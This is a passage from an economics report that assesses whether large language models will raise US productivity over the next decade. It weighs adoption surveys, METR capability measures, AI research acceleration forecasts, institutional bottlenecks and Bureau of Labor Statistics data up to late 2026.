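Someone who extrapolated the growth from the dip to the recovery would expect another 28% in the next decade, although nothing in the example would produce it.

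For a whole country, the measured gain depends on hidden investment's share of true output at each end of the window:

measured gain = (1 + true gain) × (1 − η at the end) / (1 − η at the start) − 1

Economists have only rough figures for AI's share of unmeasured investment. Syverson and his co-authors calculated that unmeasured AI investment could explain the whole shortfall in US growth in 2017 only if firms had invested $2.70 to $4.10 in unmeasured assets for every measured dollar. They thought this possible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when firms spent much less on AI. For 2026, Lichtenberg cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of roughly $280 billion in AI-related intangible spending, just under 1% of US GDP, derived from a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta.

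The true share could be higher or lower. In its March 2026 survey, the Atlanta Fed (2026) asked firms for all their AI spending, including subscriptions, hardware and training. Most AI spending goes on running costs such as subscriptions, services and training, according to the Richmond Fed (2026). Training may bring benefits for years, but a subscription used up within a month is not an investment, so the true share could be lower. It could be higher because firms may not think to report the hours their managers spend reorganising work. Semafor reports that, according to Goldman Sachs economists, spending on reorganisation usually appears in the accounts only as a cost, which masks productivity gains.

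Suppose the share is 1% at the start of the forecast and LLMs raise true output per hour by 6% over the decade.

| Hidden AI investment at the end, % of true output | Measured gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1% |
| 1 | 6.0% |
| 3 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 1.7% |

If firms are still increasing their unmeasured investment in 2035, the official figures could show less than a third of the true gain. If they have finished reorganising by then, the figures will slightly overstate it. A forecaster should therefore say whether a number refers to true output or to the output BLS will publish, because a correct forecast of either can look wrong when checked against the other.

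Unmeasured investment can hide only so much of a productivity gain. For a true gain of 20% not to show up in the official figures at all, unmeasured AI investment would have to grow from 1% of true output to more than 17%. At the current size of the US economy, that is over $5 trillion a year, or almost twenty times the estimate for 2026.

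## Which conditions differ for frontier AI

The gains from computers came late, partly because computers were at first a small share of what businesses owned and partly because firms took years to reorganise around them. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models available at a given time, may avoid both delays. A difference between the two technologies can raise a ten-year forecast by shortening the delay, so that more of the eventual gain arrives within the decade, or by making the eventual gain larger.

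| Condition | Effect on the delay | Effect on the eventual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Workers take up AI about three times as fast as the PC | Shorter | None |
| A new user needs no new equipment | Shorter | None |
| Models improve quickly while they spread | Unclear | Larger, mainly for work that is easy to check |
| Investment is already a large share of GDP | Shorter | Larger for labour productivity, if the investment pays |
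| AI can write software and draft new procedures | Somewhat shorter | Small |
| AI speeds up research | Small within ten years, on most accounts | Possibly much larger |
| Firms must still reorganise, check work and follow rules | None | None |

### Fast adoption, light use

In August 2026, 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. Among those with jobs, 40.5% used it at work. The figures come from a national survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. When they first asked, in August 2024, 28% of workers used it at work, as the Harvard Gazette (2024) reported. The tracker also compares generative AI with the personal computer, and finds that AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time. (That 44% is slightly above the tracker's headline figure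 for August.)

AI spread faster than PCs partly because people already had the equipment. An office that wanted PCs in 1985 had to buy one for each desk, whereas an office worker in 2026 can open a chatbot in a browser.

Most people still use generative AI lightly. It accounts for 5.3% of all work hours, so if users work average hours, the average user spends about 13% of the work week with it, or five hours out of 40. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that nearly 90% of users open these tools every week but only a quarter do so every day. It also notes that surveys disagree about the trend at work, with one showing a fall in use and two showing growth towards 50%.

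*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". Workers in many occupations use generative AI for many tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it. Lists of exposed tasks, like the one behind Merali's forecast, explain some of the variation in use but far from all of it. People with nearly the same job often differ in whether they use AI at all.

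Fast adoption still matters for the timing. Arnon's projection assumed that 40% to 50% of workers would use AI after ten years, but generative AI reached 44% in a little less than four. The PC took about 11 years to reach the same share, and the middle of the 1995–2004 productivity boom came roughly eight years later. If firms also need eight years after AI reaches 44%, half of the eventual gain would arrive by 2034, about year 8.5 of a forecast that starts in December 2025.

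The table spreads an eventual gain of 12.2% over time, using the same S-shaped path as earlier. The 12.2% follows from Merali's inputs with an elasticity of substitution of 1.

| What goes faster than it did with the PC | Halfway point | Years from 10% to 90% | Gain in first decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 16 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Adoption only | Year 8.5 | 20 | 5.5% |
| Adoption and everything after it, three times as fast | Year 3.3 | 6.7 | 10.8% |

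Fast adoption more than doubles the ten-year gain. But a forecaster can't use the adoption figures to decide whether the second or the third row is right, because those figures record when people started using AI, not when firms changed how they work.

AI is cheap to start using, but heavy use can be very expensive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top AI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. A person paid $1 million a year costs about $4,000 per working day. These are extreme cases. Merali left out the cost of running models because it was so small next to a professional's wages, which is reasonable for a chatbot that drafts a memo but much less so for a group of agents that works all day.

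### Models that improve while they spread

METR, which ran the trials with programmers described earlier, also measures AI models' time horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week if the answers are easy to check. In March 2025 the limit was about one hour.

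Computers also improved as they spread, but probably not at this pace. Even in the late 1990s, when prices fell by nearly 28% a year, a dollar bought only about 1.4 times as much computing as it had the year before. However, computing per dollar and AI time horizons measure different things, and a tenfold longer time horizon doesn't make anyone ten times as productive.

Some tenfold increases in the length of task AI can complete are also harder to achieve than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For these systems, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

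The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), another re-analysis, allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were consistently wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too, but this remains untested.

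The type of task matters more for a national forecast. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. METR's new tests also cover work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design AI tests for its own researchers, who found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

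AI models are also getting better at designing tests. METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" on this a year before it rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal. There are too few tasks of this kind to estimate the rate of improvement.

Work that employees give to AI seems to fall between the two. Udinmwen reports OpenAI's finding that agents complete without human help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They complete 79% of checks on training runs but fail on 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. Faisal reports that the estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were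 33 and 41 times as long.

Naam infers the longer horizons in his comparison from an index of benchmark scores. Critics have objected that the index may be a poor guide and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. But a gap that large would be hard to explain by these problems alone.

Continued improvement should still make the eventual gain larger, because each new model can do more tasks and needs less correction. The gain will probably be larger for work that is easy to check. A programmer learns within minutes whether code passes its tests, while a client may need years to find out whether a consultant's strategy was good, so a forecaster should not apply METR's growth rate to both kinds of work.

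Improvements in the models could shorten or lengthen the delay. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) describes the productivity level a firm can reach with an improving technology as a moving target. Better models make adoption worthwhile for more firms. But a firm that redesigns a process around one model may have to do it again a year later, as typists had to learn one word processor after another, so some firms will prefer to wait.

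### Investment as a share of GDP

Computers' small share of the capital stock explains why they added so little to growth in the 1980s. AI reached a large scale much sooner. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending that year. That is about 2.4% of US GDP, which is a little over $30 trillion. Some of the money goes to projects that are abroad or unrelated to AI, but the total leaves out spending by all other companies.

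For comparison, Brynjolfsson estimated that the US stock of information technology in the early 1990s was worth about 10% of a year's output, after about thirty years of investment. At the 2026 rate, four companies would spend the same share of a year's output in just over four years. This comparison somewhat overstates the relative size of AI investment, because the older figure excludes value lost to wear and obsolescence, and AI chips will lose value quickly too.

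In growth accounting, equipment adds more to output growth when it earns a larger share of national income, so the scale of AI investment matters. Suppose companies own AI equipment worth 4% of GDP, and each dollar of it must earn 50 cents a year to cover depreciation and a normal return. The equipment then earns 2% of national income, about twice the share that computers earned in 1993. If the stock grows by 30% a year, it adds 0.6 percentage points to annual output growth (0.02 × 30), about as much as computer hardware added in 1996–99 and nearly three times what computers added in the 1980s.

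The calculation assumes that customers will pay enough for AI to earn that income. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) attributes the data-centre boom to expected as well as current demand, and finds that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. If the expected demand doesn't come, companies will have built the data centres without a matching rise in output.

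Any gain of this kind is also capital deepening, so it does not support the 20% forecast, which is about TFP.

Two conditions were more favourable in the 1990s. Computer prices were falling fast, so each dollar of investment bought more every year. But Carollo and colleagues report that prices are now rising for memory chips and other data centre inputs. The United States also made more of its own computers and chips in the 1990s, and efficiency gains in making them accounted for a large part of the boom. It now has a fast-growing industry of AI developers instead, which Carollo and colleagues say already produces a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output.

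### AI that does some of the surrounding work

A factory owner who bought electric motors still needed an engineer to redesign the building. Firms that bought computers needed programmers to write the software and consultants to fit it into the business. AI can do part of this work itself, such as writing the program that connects a supplier's price list to a firm's ordering system, or drafting a new procedure for approving orders.

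AI companies have gone furthest with this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and now write code faster and run more experiments. OpenAI believes it now has the equivalent of a research intern, able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It expects overall research progress to grow more slowly than these measures of activity, because other steps limit it. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide which systems to release.

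These are employees of a software company working with their own product, so an insurer or a hospital should expect less. How much AI shortens a reorganisation also depends on which tasks take the time. Suppose a firm needs two years to write and connect software and three more to decide what to change, train staff and settle disputes about who does what. If AI makes the software work ten times as fast, the reorganisation takes 3.2 years instead of five. Making it a hundred times as fast saves only about another two months.

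At the medical products manufacturer that Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied, workers kept following an old rule on new machines. An AI system could have written a better rule, but managers would still have had to notice the problem and persuade people to change. There is good evidence that AI speeds up programming, but hardly any on whether it speeds up the rest of a reorganisation.

### AI in research

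Baily and colleagues distinguish inventions by how long they keep adding to growth. The light bulb raised productivity as it spread, then stopped adding to growth once everyone had one. The dynamo, which generates electricity, led to a long series of other inventions. The microscope made research more efficient, so it could raise growth for longer still. They find that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, but add that it may prove no more important than earlier software.

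Computers also helped scientists, and engineers used them to design better computers. AI differs in how much of the research it can do.

Early evidence from science is encouraging but uneven. Bazzichi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Hill and Stein of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Hill and Stein found that basic research increased on proteins whose structure had been unknown, relative to those scientists had already mapped. In drug discovery, other researchers found the largest benefits for drugs of medium novelty and for firms with enough expertise to recognise false leads. A new drug must still go through years of trials before it can affect national output.

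AI has a more direct effect on AI research, where a better model can be in use within months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much faster the company was progressing. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to three times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI.) Outsiders can't check this properly. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

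Permanently doubling the pace of AI progress would less than double the national gain if AI still affected the same tasks. On Merali's trend, workers with AI would be 4.17 times as productive by year ten, or 9.6 times if twenty years of progress fit into those ten. That faster progress would raise the eventual national gain from 17.6% to 29.3% with an elasticity of 1, but only from 12.7% to 17.3% with an elasticity of 0.5, because work that AI has already made cheap can't get much cheaper. Faster research would raise the gain far more if it allowed AI to take on many more kinds of work.

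### The argument for a much faster path

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that kind of progress in research. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over its own development. From METR's assessment, they calculate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress by more than the scenario assumed for this date, and that the company is about five months ahead of the scenario. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company that had one would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. Until recently, even the most confident of them gave such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

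Their forecast is about AI research, and extending it to national productivity requires further steps. The automated researchers would have to produce systems that can do most other work, including physical work, and firms would have to use those systems. Weak links, the steps that stay slow while others speed up, could limit growth at each stage. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others, also from 2026, in which growth can become explosive despite such bottlenecks, but only if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

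If this account is right, the history of computers is a poor guide, because its delays came from people having to learn, redesign and decide. Forecasters of US productivity in 2035 cannot ignore this possibility, since a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would leave eight years for the effects to arrive. A single average can hide the possibility. If output per hour has a 10% chance of doubling and a 90% chance of rising by 6%, the expected gain is 15.4%, but the most likely gain is 6%.

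The published evidence supports the first step much better than the later ones. METR's estimate has a wide range and covers only one company, where writing software is a large part of the work. Naam's figures on real tasks, if roughly right, suggest that people in the same industry still have to step in often.

### Why institutions may set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than how quickly models improve. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, a description that allows for very large effects.

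Their main example is medicine. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. Suppose a drug needs four years of discovery and eight years of trials and approval. If AI cuts discovery to one year, patients get the drug after nine years instead of twelve. If a laboratory started work on a drug in 2026, patients would then get it in 2035, at the end of a ten-year forecast.

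Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such limits as fixed. They ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing, and how regulators might work differently. They also criticise people who defend existing rules for their own sake, and mention resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. A forecaster who accepts their view still has to estimate how fast the rules will change, and the history of computers is little help.

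They are less convinced than the AI Futures Project that AI research is close to full automation. They see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents wrote. As with METR's tests of judgment, newer models may do better.

Checking is also a limit inside firms. If an agent makes a mistake in a set of accounts, the accountant who signs them is still responsible, so someone has to read them. How much time this takes depends on how often the agent succeeds. For example, an agent might complete a three-hour task 46% of the time, the rate OpenAI reported for tasks lasting two to four hours. This example assumes that a check always finds a failure, and that a person then does the whole task from scratch.

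| Time needed to check | Average human time per task | Change from three hours |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.9 hours | −38% |
| 30 minutes | 2.1 hours | −29% |
| 83 minutes | 3.0 hours | 0% |
| 2 hours | 3.6 hours | +21% |

The agent saves time only if checking its work takes less than 46% of the time the task would take by hand. Running the tests on a piece of code might take 15 minutes. To check a legal opinion, a person may have to read most of the cases they would have read to write it. Better models fail less often, but their work will still need checking until someone is willing to accept responsibility for it unchecked.

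Physical work also limits the gains from AI, in a way that office trials can't measure. A chatbot can plan a kitchen renovation in a minute, but the plumber takes as long as before. Until robots do much more of this work, faster office work will raise productivity in only part of the economy.

### Helping a worker and replacing a workflow

In nearly all the trials behind national forecasts, people did the same job with an AI assistant. A firm could instead hand the whole job to an AI agent and keep people to handle exceptions, which can have very different effects.

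An insurance claim might need a total of two hours of work from four people but take ten days because it mostly waits in queues. An assistant that halves each person's work saves one hour, and the claim still takes nearly ten days. An agent that handles the claim from start to finish, followed by a 15-minute human check, saves an hour and 45 minutes of work and could pay the customer the same day. The assistant is like an electric motor that drives a factory's old shafts and belts, while the agent is like a separate motor on each machine.

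A trial of assisted workers may therefore greatly understate what replacement could achieve. Merali's data provide some tentative evidence of this, since the best models working alone got higher grades than the people who used them. But the same trial can also make replacement look too easy, because the participants did the parts that the AI could not, such as understanding an unclear request, noticing that a figure looked wrong and knowing when to stop. If a workflow has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes only about 60% of cases without an error (0.95¹⁰).

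In the Alibaba trial, which came closer to replacement, the agent saved time on the chats it finished alone but added time to those it handed to a person. Estimating the gain from replacement requires three figures that a trial that only times people using a chatbot doesn't measure: the share of cases the agent can finish, the cost of the ones it can't, and the cost of its undetected mistakes.

A forecaster who expects replacement rather than assistance should not represent it as a bigger task-time gain from an assistance trial. The delays also differ, because a worker can start using an assistant right away, while a firm that hands over a whole workflow must first change jobs, contracts and controls. The history of slow reorganisation is therefore probably most relevant to replacement, the version of AI with the larger gain.

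### A handful of successful cases

All these comparisons rest on very few technologies. Baily and colleagues reproduce a list of 16 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants about ten thousand years ago to the internet. Only a few spread while anyone was keeping useful productivity statistics. Those few aren't independent, since computers run on electricity.

Historians also chose steam, electricity and computers with hindsight, because they transformed the economy. The list leaves out technologies that attracted as much excitement and then disappointed. Suppose ten technologies once looked equally promising, three eventually raised productivity by 12% each, and the other seven had no effect. Someone who studied only the three successes would forecast 12% for the next such technology, although the average for all ten was 3.6%. AI has already avoided some kinds of failure,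 since 40% of workers use it, but wide use does not guarantee a large productivity gain.

The same problem affects the timing. The successes show how long a payoff took when there was one, so a forecaster can't use them to decide how long to wait before concluding that none is coming. The delays also vary a lot, from about 41 years for the electric motor to about 19 for the PC. If the delay more than halves again, to about nine years, the middle of an AI boom would come in 2031, but a trend like that can be drawn from any two numbers.

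## What US workplaces and statistics show since 2023

Four years after ChatGPT's release, forecasters have surveys, company records and national statistics as well as the trials. If LLMs are raising US productivity, workers should be saving time, their employers should be producing more per hour, and the national figures should eventually improve. The evidence is fairly good for time savings, weaker for employers' output per hour, and weaker still for the national figures.

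### What workers do with the time they save

Bick, Blandin and Deming track how many Americans use generative AI and ask users how much time it saves them. In November 2024, users said AI had saved them, on average, 5.4% of their working hours in the previous week, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4% of hours. In a February 2025 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, they estimated that this could make the workforce about 1.1% more productive.

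The estimate depends on how accurately people judge their own time, and programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Users may also forget to count the time they spend checking AI output. Hazan cites a 2026 study by the software company Workday, which found that reviewing, correcting and verifying that output took 37% to 40% of the time AI appeared to save. If survey respondents left this time out, the 1.4% falls to slightly less than 0.9%.

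For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, programmers and teachers, and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their time. They spent more than 80% of the saved time on other work and less than 10% on breaks or leisure. Some of the other work was new, such as checking whether pupils had used ChatGPT for their homework.

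Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours up to the end of 2024. A reader commenting on Imas's article points out that this held even for workers who reported large productivity gains.

Productivity could still have risen without changing hours or pay. An accountant who finishes one report early and starts another works the same hours, and the employer may take years to raise the accountant's pay, or may never raise it. A pay rise that reflected only part of a 3% saving would also be hard to detect. The Danish result is much harder to reconcile with a large gain that employers noticed and rewarded quickly.

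### What executives and company accounts show

In February 2026 the National Bureau of Economic Research published a survey of about 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to Hazan, more than 80% reported no change in productivity, measured as sales volume per employee, over the previous three years. The share of their firms using AI had risen from 61% to 71% in about a year.

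These answers are compatible with a small average gain. If one firm in five became 5% more productive and the others stayed the same, the average gain among firms of equal size would be 1%, close to the estimate based on workers' time savings. The executives expected more in future, but on average they expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years, or about 0.5% a year. Merali's forecast requires 1.8% a year.

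Hazan also reports a survey by the accounting firm PwC, in which 30% of chief executives said AI had increased their revenue and 22% said it had increased their costs. Some of the extra revenue may have come at rivals' expense.

Company accounts would be better evidence than executives' impressions, but the best-known study is too old to cover chatbots. Tania Babina and colleagues studied US listed companies in the 2010s and found that those investing more in AI staff increased sales and employment faster. As the same comment on Imas's article notes, they found no link between this investment and sales per worker or TFP.

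Software teams provide a more recent example of a gain at one stage of a firm's work that doesn't carry through to the next. Another reader of Imas's article cites data from Faros, a company that analyses how software teams work, showing that pull requests rose by 98% but the time needed to review them rose by 91%. If reviewers were already busy, much of the extra code would have waited for review.

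Official figures for corporations look more encouraging. According to BLS, output per hour at nonfinancial corporations was 3.1% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with 2.2% for all nonfarm business. Nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose 17.8%. Labour's share of output across nonfarm business fell to 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

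Figures like these would appear if firms kept the gains from AI, but also if they raised prices faster than wages. Over the year, the price of nonfarm output rose by 5.0%, while hourly pay rose by 3.7%.

### Productivity growth up to the third quarter of 2026

US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) reports. Output per hour rose by about 1.2% between the second and third quarters, and the annual rate is the growth that would result if that pace continued for a whole year.

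Productivity rose 2.4% over the full year. The first estimate, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was slightly lower. Year-over-year growth was 2.5% in the third quarter of 2025, so it has not accelerated since then.

Quarters of very fast productivity growth often come before slow ones. Productivity grew at a rate of 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025, then 1.6% and 0.8% in the next two. BLS also revises the figures as fuller data arrive. The table compares some first estimates with later ones. The later figures for 2025 are from September 2026, and those for 2026 are from December.

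| Quarter | First estimate, % annual rate | Later estimate, % annual rate | Revision, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 2.4 | 4.2 | +1.8 |
| Q3 2025 | 4.9 | 5.2 | +0.3 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.8 | 1.6 | −1.2 |
| Q2 2026 | 1.4 | 2.1 | +0.7 |
| Q3 2026 | 3.6 | 4.9 | +1.3 |

The average revision, up or down, is 1.1 points, so a conclusion about AI based on the first figure for a single quarter could easily have changed a few months later.

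Yearly figures are steadier, but the average depends heavily on the starting year. The next table uses the index and growth rates in FRED.

| Starting year | Average growth in output per hour up to 2025, % a year |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.2 |
| 2021 | 1.4 |
| 2022 | 2.5 |

The pandemic explains much of the difference. Productivity rose by 5.5% in 2020, partly because less-skilled workers were more likely to lose their jobs, and fell by 1.6% in 2022. A comparison that begins with ChatGPT's release therefore starts from a low point. The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US Productivity Rebounds* shows a similar contrast in quarterly data, where productivity has grown by 2.0% a year since the end of 2019 but by only 1.3% a year since early 2021.

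The rate since 2019 is the fairest of the three because it covers both the jump and the fall. It is higher than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the BLS average of 2.1% since 1947, so the United States has returned to its normal long-run rate.

TFP, the measure that Merali's 20% strictly refers to, has improved less. The figures below are from BLS.

| Period | Labour productivity growth, % a year | TFP growth, % a year |
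|---|---|---|
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

TFP growth nearly halved in 2025, even though more firms were using AI and the models were much better. It was only 0.2 percentage points above its 2007–2019 average. One year proves little, but a forecaster who credits AI with 2024's faster growth has to explain why growth slowed in 2025.

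### The dispute over causes

Economists who think AI has begun to raise productivity point to faster growth than in the 2010s. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* reports that trend productivity growth rose from less than 2% between 2009 and 2019 to 2.5%. According to Hazan, researchers at the St. Louis Fed estimate that productivity rose 1.9 percentage points above its 2015–2019 trend in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The 1.1% gain calculated from workers' answers could account for more than half of that increase if every hour saved had gone into useful work.

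Growth accounting gives some further support. Hazan reports an estimate by Bontadini, Corrado, Haskel and Jona-Lasinio that software and AI capital contributed about half of US labour productivity growth in 2017–2024, and half of the recent acceleration of 1.2 points. However, the estimate combines AI with ordinary software, which firms have been buying in growing amounts for decades, and more than half of the period came before ChatGPT.

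Other economists see an ordinary upswing, in which firms get more out of their existing staff. In summer 2025, The Productivity Institute's *Q2 2025 US Productivity Growth Rebounds in 2025 Second Quarter* said the recent gains might be cyclical, though it acknowledged that the effects of new technology could be emerging.

GDP grew at a 4.3% rate in the third quarter of 2026, but employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month. Reuters suggests that higher productivity could explain the slow hiring. It is also possible that slow hiring is raising productivity. Firms that are nervous about the future may put off hiring and ask their existing staff to do more, which raises output per hour for a while. If so, productivity growth should weaken when they start hiring again or when their staff can't keep up the pace.

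Errors in counting hours could also exaggerate the improvement. BLS estimates hours mainly from a monthly survey of employers, then later adjusts the survey to match fuller records from state unemployment insurance. The Productivity Institute points out that many employers include unauthorised immigrants in the survey but leave them out of the insurance records, which require names and Social Security numbers. The adjustment would then remove these workers' hours, although their output may still be counted.

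A constant gap of this kind would affect the level of measured productivity but not its growth. If the missing share of hours rose from 1.0% to 1.5% over two years, the increase would add about 0.25 percentage points a year to measured growth. The Productivity Institute thinks the effect may have grown in 2024 and 2025 but gives no estimate of its size.

The national average can also rise because the mix of work changes. Suppose half of all hours are in restaurants that produce $50 an hour and half are in software firms that produce $150, so the average is $100. If one hour in every hundred moves from restaurants to software, the average rises to $101, although neither industry produces more per hour than before.

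BLS's measure of workforce skill, based on age, education and sex, rose by 2.8% in 2020 but by only 0.6% in both 2024 and 2025. A more skilled workforce therefore explains little of the recent acceleration in productivity. The measure does not rule out a shift between industries as a cause.

These explanations could all be true at once, and AI could also have made a modest contribution. For example, AI could have added 0.3 points a year while a cyclical upswing added 0.6.

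### How AI investment raises output before anyone benefits from AI

The national accounts include a new data centre in output when it is built, whether or not anyone later makes good use of it. Building data centres can therefore raise output per hour if the people who build and equip them produce more per hour than the average worker.

Suppose an economy works 1,000 hours and produces $100 an hour. Ten of those hours then move to data-centre projects that produce $250 an hour because the work uses expensive machinery. Total output rises from $100,000 to $101,500, so output per hour rises by 1.5%, even though nobody has become better at their job or used the new AI. The gain stops growing when hours stop moving, and disappears if the projects end and people return to their old work. The boom can also keep factories and construction crews busier, which raises output per hour as any other upswing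 would.

Spending on AI services affects measured output differently from spending on data centres. If a law firm spends $1,000 on a chatbot that turns out to be useless, the AI company and its suppliers add $1,000 to output. But statisticians subtract what a firm buys from other businesses, so the law firm's contribution falls by $1,000 and total output does not change. They don't subtract the purchase of a data centre, because they treat it as an investment.

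Imports limit how much investment boosts US output. If a US company buys $10 billion of foreign-made servers, investment rises by $10 billion, but statisticians also subtract $10 billion for imports. Only American work, such as designing the chips and constructing the building that houses the servers, adds to US output.

This may be why people disagree about how much the boom has contributed. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked fast productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 to heavy AI spending. But Goldman Sachs chief economist Jan Hatzius said in early 2026 that AI investment had added "basically zero" to US GDP growth in 2025, as Hazan reports.

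Once the servers are running, any growth they bring counts as capital deepening, not TFP. That effect was hard to see through 2025. BLS estimates that extra capital per hour worked contributed 0.9 percentage points to labour productivity growth in 2025, down from 1.1 in 2024. The 2025 estimate is rough because BLS divided capital into six broad types instead of the usual 90. A large increase could still appear in 2026, when the biggest AI companies spent far more.

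### Whether heavy users of AI have sped up more

If AI use were raising productivity, productivity growth should have sped up most in the industries that use AI most, as it did among heavy users of computers in Stiroh's study of the late 1990s. In November 2025 Bick, Blandin and Deming reported that industries whose workers said they saved more time with AI tended to have faster productivity growth relative to their own pre-pandemic trends. They did not claim that AI had caused the difference, and industries that adopt new software early may have been improving for other reasons.

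Official data for 2024 give limited support. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) compares 2019–2024 with 2007–2019. TFP's contribution to growth was 0.3 points higher in the later period, and professional and technical services accounted for 0.2 points of that rise. These services employ consultants, lawyers and programmers, who use LLMs a lot. But the later period starts three years before ChatGPT, and the comparison does not show when the improvement began.

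The figures for 2025 are less favourable. TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries, according to Targeted News Service's summary of the November 2026 release. In 2024, it had risen in 13 of 21. Wholesale trade led in 2025, and retail trade and farming led in 2024. Surveys usually find the heaviest use of AI elsewhere, in information, finance and professional services.

Labour productivity was also strongest in trade. The table shows how many industries' productivity rose in 2025, based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity News Releases*.

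| Group | Industries with rising output per hour in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale and retail trade | 35 of 46 | 76% |
| Selected services | 15 of 30 | 50% |
| Manufacturing and mining | 41 of 85 | 48% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026) reports that output per hour in wholesale trade rose by 4.4%, as output grew by 3.1% and hours fell by 1.2%. Wholesalers may have used AI to manage stock or process orders, but they could also have gained from older software, warehouse machinery or more business.

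Productivity changes vary widely across service industries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) found that labor productivity fell 10.8% in wired telecommunications, where output dropped 8.3% while hours rose 2.8%. Few people would attribute that fall to AI, and forecasters should be equally careful about attributing a rise of the same size to it.

Manufacturing has contributed little to the recent strong productivity growth. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour grew at a rate of 4.9% in nonfarm business but fell at a rate of 0.5% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Jumps 4.9% in Third Quarter 2026* (2026). BLS measures output differently in the two series, so the gap is only approximate. The gap is consistent with LLMs raising productivity first in office work, but growth concentrated in services for any other reason could also explain it.

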